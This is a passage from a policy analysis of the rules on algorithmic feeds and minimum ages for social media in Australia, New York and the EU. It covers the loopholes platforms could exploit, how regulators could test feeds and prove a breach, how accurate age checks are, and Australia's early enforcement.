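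Australia's wording leaves a different gap. The government's September draft of the duty of care defines a recommender feature as one that displays material "while the end-user is using the service". The guidance on the minimum-age test uses almost the same words. A lock-screen alert or an email full of recommended posts reaches people when they are not using the service. Deleting the phrase would close the gap.

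### Staying below New York's 20% share

New York's Act covers a platform only if users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds. If Lantern, the hypothetical photo-sharing network, moved its discover feed to a separate app, that app would exceed the threshold because people would spend nearly all their time there on the feed. But if only 4 million of Lantern's 6 million users installed the new app, it might qualify for the exemption for platforms with fewer than 5 million monthly users.

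Merging services could be more effective. From March to August, Lantern's users spent 51.6 million of their 250 million hours on the discover feed, just over the threshold. If the company combined the network with a messaging app that accounted for another 50 million hours, the share would fall to 17%, even though children would see as many recommended photos as before.

No service is known to have used either tactic yet. The share probably matters most to games and streaming services, which Crowell & Moring thinks the Act could cover, because people do much more there than scroll through users' posts. New York could prevent splitting by counting a company's related apps together when it applies the size exemption. It could prevent dilution by also covering any feed that a certain number of minors use, whatever else the service offers.

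### Asking until someone agrees

Laws that let people consent to a personalised feed give platforms a reason to keep asking. If a user has a 3% chance of accepting each prompt, there is a 46% chance that they will accept at least once in 20 prompts. The chance varies between people, and some would refuse every time, but a company that keeps asking will get some consents from people who mostly said no.

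Meta did something similar in the Netherlands until a court intervened. Its apps returned people to the personalised feed, so they had to opt out of it again.

In New York, minors must "affirmatively seek access" to the feed before the parental-consent process begins, according to Crowell & Moring. That should stop a platform from starting the process itself, but a locked "For You" tab at the top of the screen could have much the same effect, because children who see it might press their parents to consent.

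Australia's government plans to make platforms repeatedly offer users the choice to switch off algorithmic feeds, according to The Next Web's *Australia will make platforms prompt users to switch off algorithmic feeds*. Communications minister Anika Wells said users would "have the ability to make that choice over and over", as The Nightly's *Social media laws* reported. Platforms could use the prompts to win back people who have left the personalised feed. The minister's rules could prevent this by allowing reminders only for people still using it.

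### Viewers without accounts

Services don't need to redesign anything to keep showing recommended videos to logged-out children in Australia, because the minimum-age law restricts only accounts.

A company might go further and try to escape the feature test altogether. Under the eSafety Commissioner's guidance, a service that selects posts using information from someone's account has a recommender feature whether or not that person is logged in. A service therefore can't escape the test by logging people out, recognising their browsers and continuing to use their account histories. But a cookie on the phone of a child who has never had an account contains no account information. A service could personalise everyone's feed using cookies alone and argue that it has no recommender feature.

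The service would still have to avoid the test for logged-in features, which applies if only account holders get an endless feed, feedback counts or disappearing posts. It could open its endless feed to everybody. The rule therefore gives some companies a reason to show children without accounts the features that the government considers harmful. Feedback counts may be harder to open up, because the guidance describes them as information shown to the person who posted, and a visitor without an account has posted nothing.

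New York's definition includes information associated with a device, so a service cannot avoid it by using cookies to personalise its feed. Australia's draft duty of care lists an endless feed as a harmful design feature in its own right, whether or not the user has an account. A social media service would have to keep that feature from operating for under-16s, as far as reasonably practicable, even if the service personalised nothing.

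### Games and messaging apps

Some services fall outside Australia's minimum-age rule because of what people mainly use them for. In March 2026, the Australian Government's *Social media minimum age update targets harmful tools* confirmed that the new feature test did not affect Roblox, Discord, WhatsApp or Google Classroom, which the eSafety Commissioner had already assessed as excluded.

A social network can't qualify for an exclusion simply by adding a few games or calling itself a messenger. The guidance gives more weight to how people use a service than to how the company describes it. It suggests asking whether people would still use the service in the same way without its social features. Location sharing, public chat rooms or public forum channels make it unlikely that a messaging app's main purpose is private communication, although WhatsApp has public channels and is still excluded.

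Roblox, where people play games made by other users, has a good argument for being excluded, because many children would presumably keep playing without the chat. In September 2025 the company promised to switch off chat by default until it had estimated a user's age, and it introduced those age estimates in Australia that December. If children kept playing as much after the change, that would support the regulator's view that Roblox is mainly a gaming service.

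It would not show that Roblox is safe. The company also promised to make under-16s' accounts private by default and restrict contact from adults they don't know. According to Gascoyne and colleagues, the eSafety Commissioner said in February 2026 that it would test whether Roblox had kept its commitments, citing concerns about grooming. The commissioner later ordered Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam to explain how they deal with grooming, sexual extortion and violent extremism. Companies that don't answer face penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

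A child can therefore lose an Instagram account under the minimum-age rule but keep a Roblox account, even though the same regulator is also concerned about Roblox. The exemption matters less now that Parliament has passed a duty of care, which also covers games, as ABC News reported in *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The September draft would also let the minister declare a service to be social media under the duty, so a game that gradually became a social network could lose its special treatment without a new Act.

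### When a disabled feature still counts

Australia's March 2026 rules block the easiest way around its feature test, which would have been to switch the recommender off by default and then invite people to turn it on. Gascoyne and colleagues explain that a feature counts if people can use it at all, even if it is off by default or users can disable it.

Under the regulator's guidance, even a feed that stops at the bottom can count as endless if swiping down adds new posts. Most social media apps add posts this way, including those that show posts in time order, so a service that reserves such a feed for members meets the feature test.

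A drawback of the rule on disabled features is that it gives a service no legal benefit for making a feature optional. Suppose a forum has none of the listed features, but one in ten of its adult members would like recommendations. It considers building a feed that is off by default and unavailable to anyone under 16. Adding the feed would bring the forum under the minimum-age rule, if it met the other conditions, and it would have to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. It would have the same duty if it showed the feed to everyone. The forum can either leave the feed unbuilt, even though some adults want it, or build it and accept the duty, in which case this law gives it no further reason to keep the feed off by default.

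Australia's rule counts features even if they are off by default, closed to children and never promoted. If it exempted them, the regulator would have to keep checking settings and prompts across many services, so the blunter rule is much easier to enforce.

The duty of care treats settings differently from the minimum-age rule, under which an off switch for algorithmic feeds makes no difference. The September draft requires social media services to ensure that harmful design features "do not operate" for under-16s, so switching a recommender off for those children helps a company comply. The Act that Parliament passed also requires an off switch for algorithmic feeds, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

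### Dropping ranking that keeps people safe

A company can also avoid these laws by showing posts in time order, which lawmakers seem to want, but this may make the service worse. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) warns that chronological feeds and blanket bans on personalisation can reward spammers.

Suppose someone follows 200 accounts. If 199 of them post once a day and one posts 50 times, the frequent poster supplies a fifth of the chronological feed. Other accounts then have a reason to copy it. If ten of the 200 post 50 times a day, they fill 72% of the feed between them. X's ranking system discourages this by lowering the score of an author's second and later posts, which a strictly chronological feed can't do. Users can unfollow accounts that post too often, but that doesn't remove them from a public list of the newest posts, where anyone can appear.

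The service could also no longer demote "borderline content", which nearly breaks a rule. The eSafety Commissioner notes that platforms routinely limit the reach of such content by demoting it. Some users might welcome the change, since platforms often don't explain these demotions, but a child could see more material that almost counts as encouraging self-harm.

New York doesn't force companies to make this trade. A platform there can still demote spam or clickbait in a feed of followed accounts, provided it doesn't use other information about the viewer, but that is difficult to prove. A modern ranking system may combine dozens of predictions, many of them based on the user's history, and a cautious company might find it cheaper to sort by date than to separate the permitted predictions from the rest. A small service with few engineers would have the most reason to do this.

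Services have less incentive to drop their recommenders in the EU, where a date-ordered feed still counts as a recommender system and the largest platforms have to assess its risks. In the UK, a service with between 7 million and 34 million users might leave Category 1 by dropping its recommender, but it would also lose the recommender's ability to demote spam, scams and abuse. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by stating that ranking to limit such content doesn't count as recommending. Meta's settlement with the American states includes a similar provision for the chronological feed it must offer teenagers. A company could abuse the exception by calling ordinary engagement ranking a safety measure, so the wording would have to limit which data the safety system can use.

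## How regulators detect and prove a breach

A limit on the data a feed may use works only if someone outside the company can check what data the feed uses. New York's attorney general would have to prove that a platform chose posts using prohibited information about a user whose age it hadn't checked. In California, until the end of 2026, the state must also prove that the platform actually knew the user was a minor. To enforce the EU's risk duties, the European Commission needs evidence that a feed's design contributes to a harm and that the company assessed the risk badly or did too little about it.

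Under Australia's minimum-age law, a working "for you" page is nearly enough to prove that a service has a recommender feature, and the regulator doesn't have to show what the page recommended to a particular child. But the eSafety Commissioner can't declare that a service is covered by the law. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) explains that the courts decide this unless the minister makes a rule. A platform facing a penalty can therefore argue that the law never applied to it.

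### Testing a feed from outside

Suppose the photo-sharing network Lantern tells New York that users who haven't passed an age check now see only a list of popular photos, the same for everyone. Investigators could test this by setting up 12 new accounts on identical phones, with the same language settings and no followed accounts. For a week, they linger on dieting photos with six accounts chosen at random and on gardening photos with the other six. Then they open the list on all 12 accounts at the same moment and record the first 50 posts on each.

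Suppose two accounts with the same history have 40 of the 50 posts in common on average, and two with different histories have 22. Accounts with the same history still differ by 10 posts, perhaps because Lantern's servers update at different times. Accounts with different histories differ by 28, and the additional 18 are the apparent effect of viewing history. There are 462 ways to divide 12 accounts into two groups of six. If history made no difference, the real division would produce the widest gap only once in 462 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

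Other explanations are harder to exclude. Because feeds react to how people scroll, software should move through the final 50 posts at the same speed on every phone. If each group used its own internet connection, a difference in location could look like an effect of the accounts' history. Companies also constantly run experiments on their users, and with only six accounts in a group, two or three in the same experiment could distort the group's average. The app might also recognise automated accounts and show them a cleaner feed, as Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and lowered their emissions during them.

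A negative result proves less than a positive one, because Lantern might ignore how long people look at photos but use their likes or searches, which this test didn't vary.

Test accounts can also provide evidence of some harms. Costello and colleagues distinguish between exposure to harmful material, escalation to more extreme material, and compulsive engagement. An automated account can measure the first two, for example by recording how many dieting videos appear and how quickly they become more extreme. Evidence of compulsive engagement, such as lost sleep, has to come from people.

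EU data protection law entitles people to obtain their viewing histories, which researchers can ask them to donate. These files show what real teenagers watched, but volunteers may not be typical. The survey of TikTok addiction had viewing data for only 107 of its 1,590 respondents. The files also rarely record why the system chose a video.

### Evidence from inside the company

Source code shows what a ranking system can do, but not always what it did on a given day. X's published code is missing at least one switch, and the weights changed several times between August and December. Investigators therefore also need logs of which version of the model chose each post and what information it used.

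With such logs, a regulator could have the company rerun a past request with the viewing history removed. If the order of the posts changes, the system was using that history. This avoids most of the problems with test accounts, but the company would be testing itself, so the regulator would need engineers who could check the work. Searching the code for "watch history" wouldn't be enough, because a system may first compress that history into a list of numbers representing the user's tastes.

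Emails and board papers are better evidence of what a company knew about a risk or a child's age. The European Commission relied partly on internal documents in its TikTok case.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission and national regulators can require a very large platform to provide data they need to monitor compliance, and to explain how its recommender systems work. Since October 2025, academic researchers have also been able to apply for non-public data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the platform's home country, often Ireland, decides on the application, and the platform can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets.

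The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, so a researcher couldn't use Article 40 just to check whether an app obeys New York's law. The Act also requires platforms to give researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so.

### Why feed rules for minors need age checks

A company can give children a different feed only if it knows which users are children. Otherwise it has to restrict everyone's feed. Age assurance means estimating or verifying a user's age, for example by checking identity documents or bank records, estimating age from a face scan, or inferring it from behaviour.

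California's current rule depends on what a company knows about a user's age, which gives companies a reason not to find out who is a minor. When the duty to determine users' ages starts on 1 January 2027, the argument in court will shift to whether the company's method was good enough. Under the current rule, if a 15-year-old typed in a false birth date, the company could say it was deceived. After the change, the state could reply that relying on a typed date was unreasonable.

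Face scans are least reliable for people close to the age limit. The table below is based on a hypothetical tool whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. It shows how many people of each age would pass if the law set a limit of 16 and the company required an estimated age of either 16 or 18.

| Actual age | Pass with an estimate of 16 or more | Pass with an estimate of 18 or more |
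|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2% | Under 1% |
| 14 | 16% | 2% |
| 15 | 31% | 7% |
| 17 | 69% | 31% |
| 20 | 98% | 84% |
| 25 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The stricter cut-off stops most 15-year-olds, but it also rejects 69% of 17-year-olds and 16% of 20-year-olds. Those users are old enough and would need another check, probably with an identity document.

Repeated attempts weaken either cut-off. If each scan were independent, a 15-year-old with a 31% chance of passing would have an 84% chance of passing at least once in five tries. The real figure should be lower, since the tool is likely to make similar errors about the same face.

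Most of the people who lose privacy to age checks are adults, because most users are adults. Lantern has 6 million users in New York, 300,000 of them minors, so if everyone wanted the personalised feed, it would have to check 19 adults for every child. Identity documents are also attractive to thieves. In 2025 Discord disclosed that hackers had breached one of its contractors and might have obtained ID photos that about 70,000 users had submitted for age checks.

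Inferring age from behaviour means people don't have to provide documents, but it requires more profiling. Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*, reports that Meta uses AI to scan Australians' posts and captions for clues such as birthday parties and school grades. A law against profiling children to personalise their feeds may therefore lead a company to profile all its users to estimate their age.

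Under New York's Act, platforms must delete age-check data immediately after use, unless the law requires them to keep it. This protects users but leaves the attorney general with fewer records to inspect, so investigators may have to run their own tests of the age checks.

### Australia's first year of enforcement

Australia's minimum-age rule took effect on 10 December 2025, and the eSafety Commissioner sent the first legally binding requests for information the next day. By March 2026 the regulator had sent 23 of these requests to ten platforms and was investigating five: Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

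The platforms reported removing or restricting about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, and more than 300,000 others by March. Many children have several accounts, some of them unused, so these totals don't show how many children lost access. The eSafety Commissioner's March 2026 compliance update described four main failings:

- At least one platform invited children who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check and raise it.
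- Some platforms allowed ten or more attempts at the same check, although good practice is no more than five.
- Parents had trouble reporting underage accounts, and some platforms demanded proof such as a lawyer's letter.
- Most platforms did not run an independent age check at or near sign-up, so a child could often join by entering a false birth date.

The regulator said it needed more evidence to prove a breach. The law requires platforms to take reasonable steps, so the regulator has to show that a platform's systems as a whole were inadequate, not just that some children still had accounts.

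Four surveys found that many under-16s stayed on social media despite Australia's ban. Two were by the regulator and two were independent. The more rigorous independent survey followed more than 400 teenagers before and after the ban began, according to Angus and Parker in *Australia's social media ban has an enforcement problem*. The other was a market-research survey by Pureprofile, which AdNews reported in June in *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026).

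| Survey | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| eSafety, January–February | Children aged 8 to 15, as reported by 898 parents | Share with an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3% |
| eSafety, March–April | Children aged 10 to 15 | Share with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% |
| Academic study, after three months | Participants under 16 | More than 85% still used restricted platforms |
| Pureprofile, published in June | Children under 16 | 78% still used social media |

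The lower figures measure account ownership among all children, including many who never had an account. The higher figures measure use, which can include legally watching without an account. Parents may also have overestimated the drop. In eSafety's later survey, the share of parents who didn't know that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%.

Children's reasons for still having an account mainly concerned what the platforms had done or failed to do. Of those who kept an account, 50.2% told eSafety that the platform hadn't yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18.2% that it had estimated their age wrongly. Many children had also listed their own age as 16 or over (37.1%). Few used a VPN, which disguises a user's location. Pureprofile found that only 31% of children had ever taken a face scan for age verification, and close to half of those said they had passed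 as over 16.

### From findings to court

The regulator had hoped to decide on enforcement in at least some of the five cases by mid-2026. On 29 June the government instead introduced a bill to strengthen the regulator's powers, and the House of Representatives passed it two days later, according to *Australia* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The regulator could already demand information, but the bill would let it demand documents too. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions board minutes and internal emails. The bill would also let the regulator get evidence from age-check companies and app stores to test what platforms told it, according to *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law* (Albanese and Wells).

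The opposition and the Greens delayed the bill by sending it to a Senate committee (The Policymaker, *The policy cycle propelled social media age restrictions*, 2026). Out-Law News reported an objection that the original law hadn't had enough time to work. The committee still backed the bill in August, according to So's *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority* (2026).

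By 20 October the regulator had its new powers, and communications minister Anika Wells said it was using them to prepare a Federal Court case over all five services. It had not yet filed one, and appears not to have done so by early December, almost a year after the rule took effect. Meta says it is complying, and argues that phone operating systems or app stores should check ages once for every app. The regulator noted in March that some platforms had called for this for years but hadn't adopted the available age signals.

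### Fines, staff and private lawsuits

The bill doubled the maximum penalty from A$49.5 million to A$99 million. InternetUA's *Австралія готує судові позови проти Facebook, TikTok та YouTube* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relies on Bloomberg, gives the new maximum as A$109.2 million. Both figures could be right, because Australian law sets fines in penalty units, and a rise of about 10% in the unit's value would explain the difference. The old maximum probably still applies to breaches before the change.

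The higher figure is about US$76 million, a little over three hours of Meta's 2025 revenue. Angus and Parker note that an official review had recommended allowing fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover. Australia's new duty of care allows fines of that size, which for Meta could reach about US$10 billion, more than 100 times the age rule's maximum.

Regulators need a source of money other than fines to pay investigators. The European Commission charges the largest platforms an annual fee to supervise them, capped at 0.05% of each company's worldwide net income. New York's attorney general has to fit cases about recommendation feeds around other work, such as charity fraud and tenants' rights.

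Private lawyers can add money and staff. *Meta Sued in Australia Over Alleged Harm to Children* (de Guzman, 2026) reported a class action in October, days after Wells said the regulator was preparing its case. In the United States, plaintiffs can also obtain a company's internal documents before trial. But they generally have to prove that the platform injured them, while New York's attorney general only has to prove that a feed broke the rule. Costello and colleagues suggest independent audits that would measure harm and give courts better evidence. An endowment of the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, funded their work, and such evidence would help the group's members win cases.

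### One app under many national laws

By July 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, China and Brazil had also adopted age limits for social media. At least 24 other countries were considering them, according to The Policymaker. A company can usually comply with all such laws by applying the strictest one everywhere or by adapting the app for each country.

American officials have given companies a reason to limit each change to the country that requires it. The US government warned that Australia's duty of care would lead to censorship of lawful speech, the Associated Press reported. In August 2025, the head of the Federal Trade Commission told American technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign governments might break US consumer law. If a company does limit a change to one country, a regulator has to test the app from inside that country, because results from elsewhere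 may not apply.

Courts may also refuse to let a regulator act outside its own country. In 2024 Australia's eSafety Commissioner tried to make X hide videos of a Sydney church stabbing from users worldwide. X had blocked them only in Australia. The Federal Court declined to extend a temporary order against X, and the regulator dropped the case.

Wells is trying to build an alliance of countries to press the largest companies on child safety. Its members could share methods for testing feeds with matched accounts, since the apps are largely the same everywhere. They would find it harder to share evidence from inside the companies. The eSafety Commissioner has withheld even the number of accounts each platform removed, to protect its investigations.
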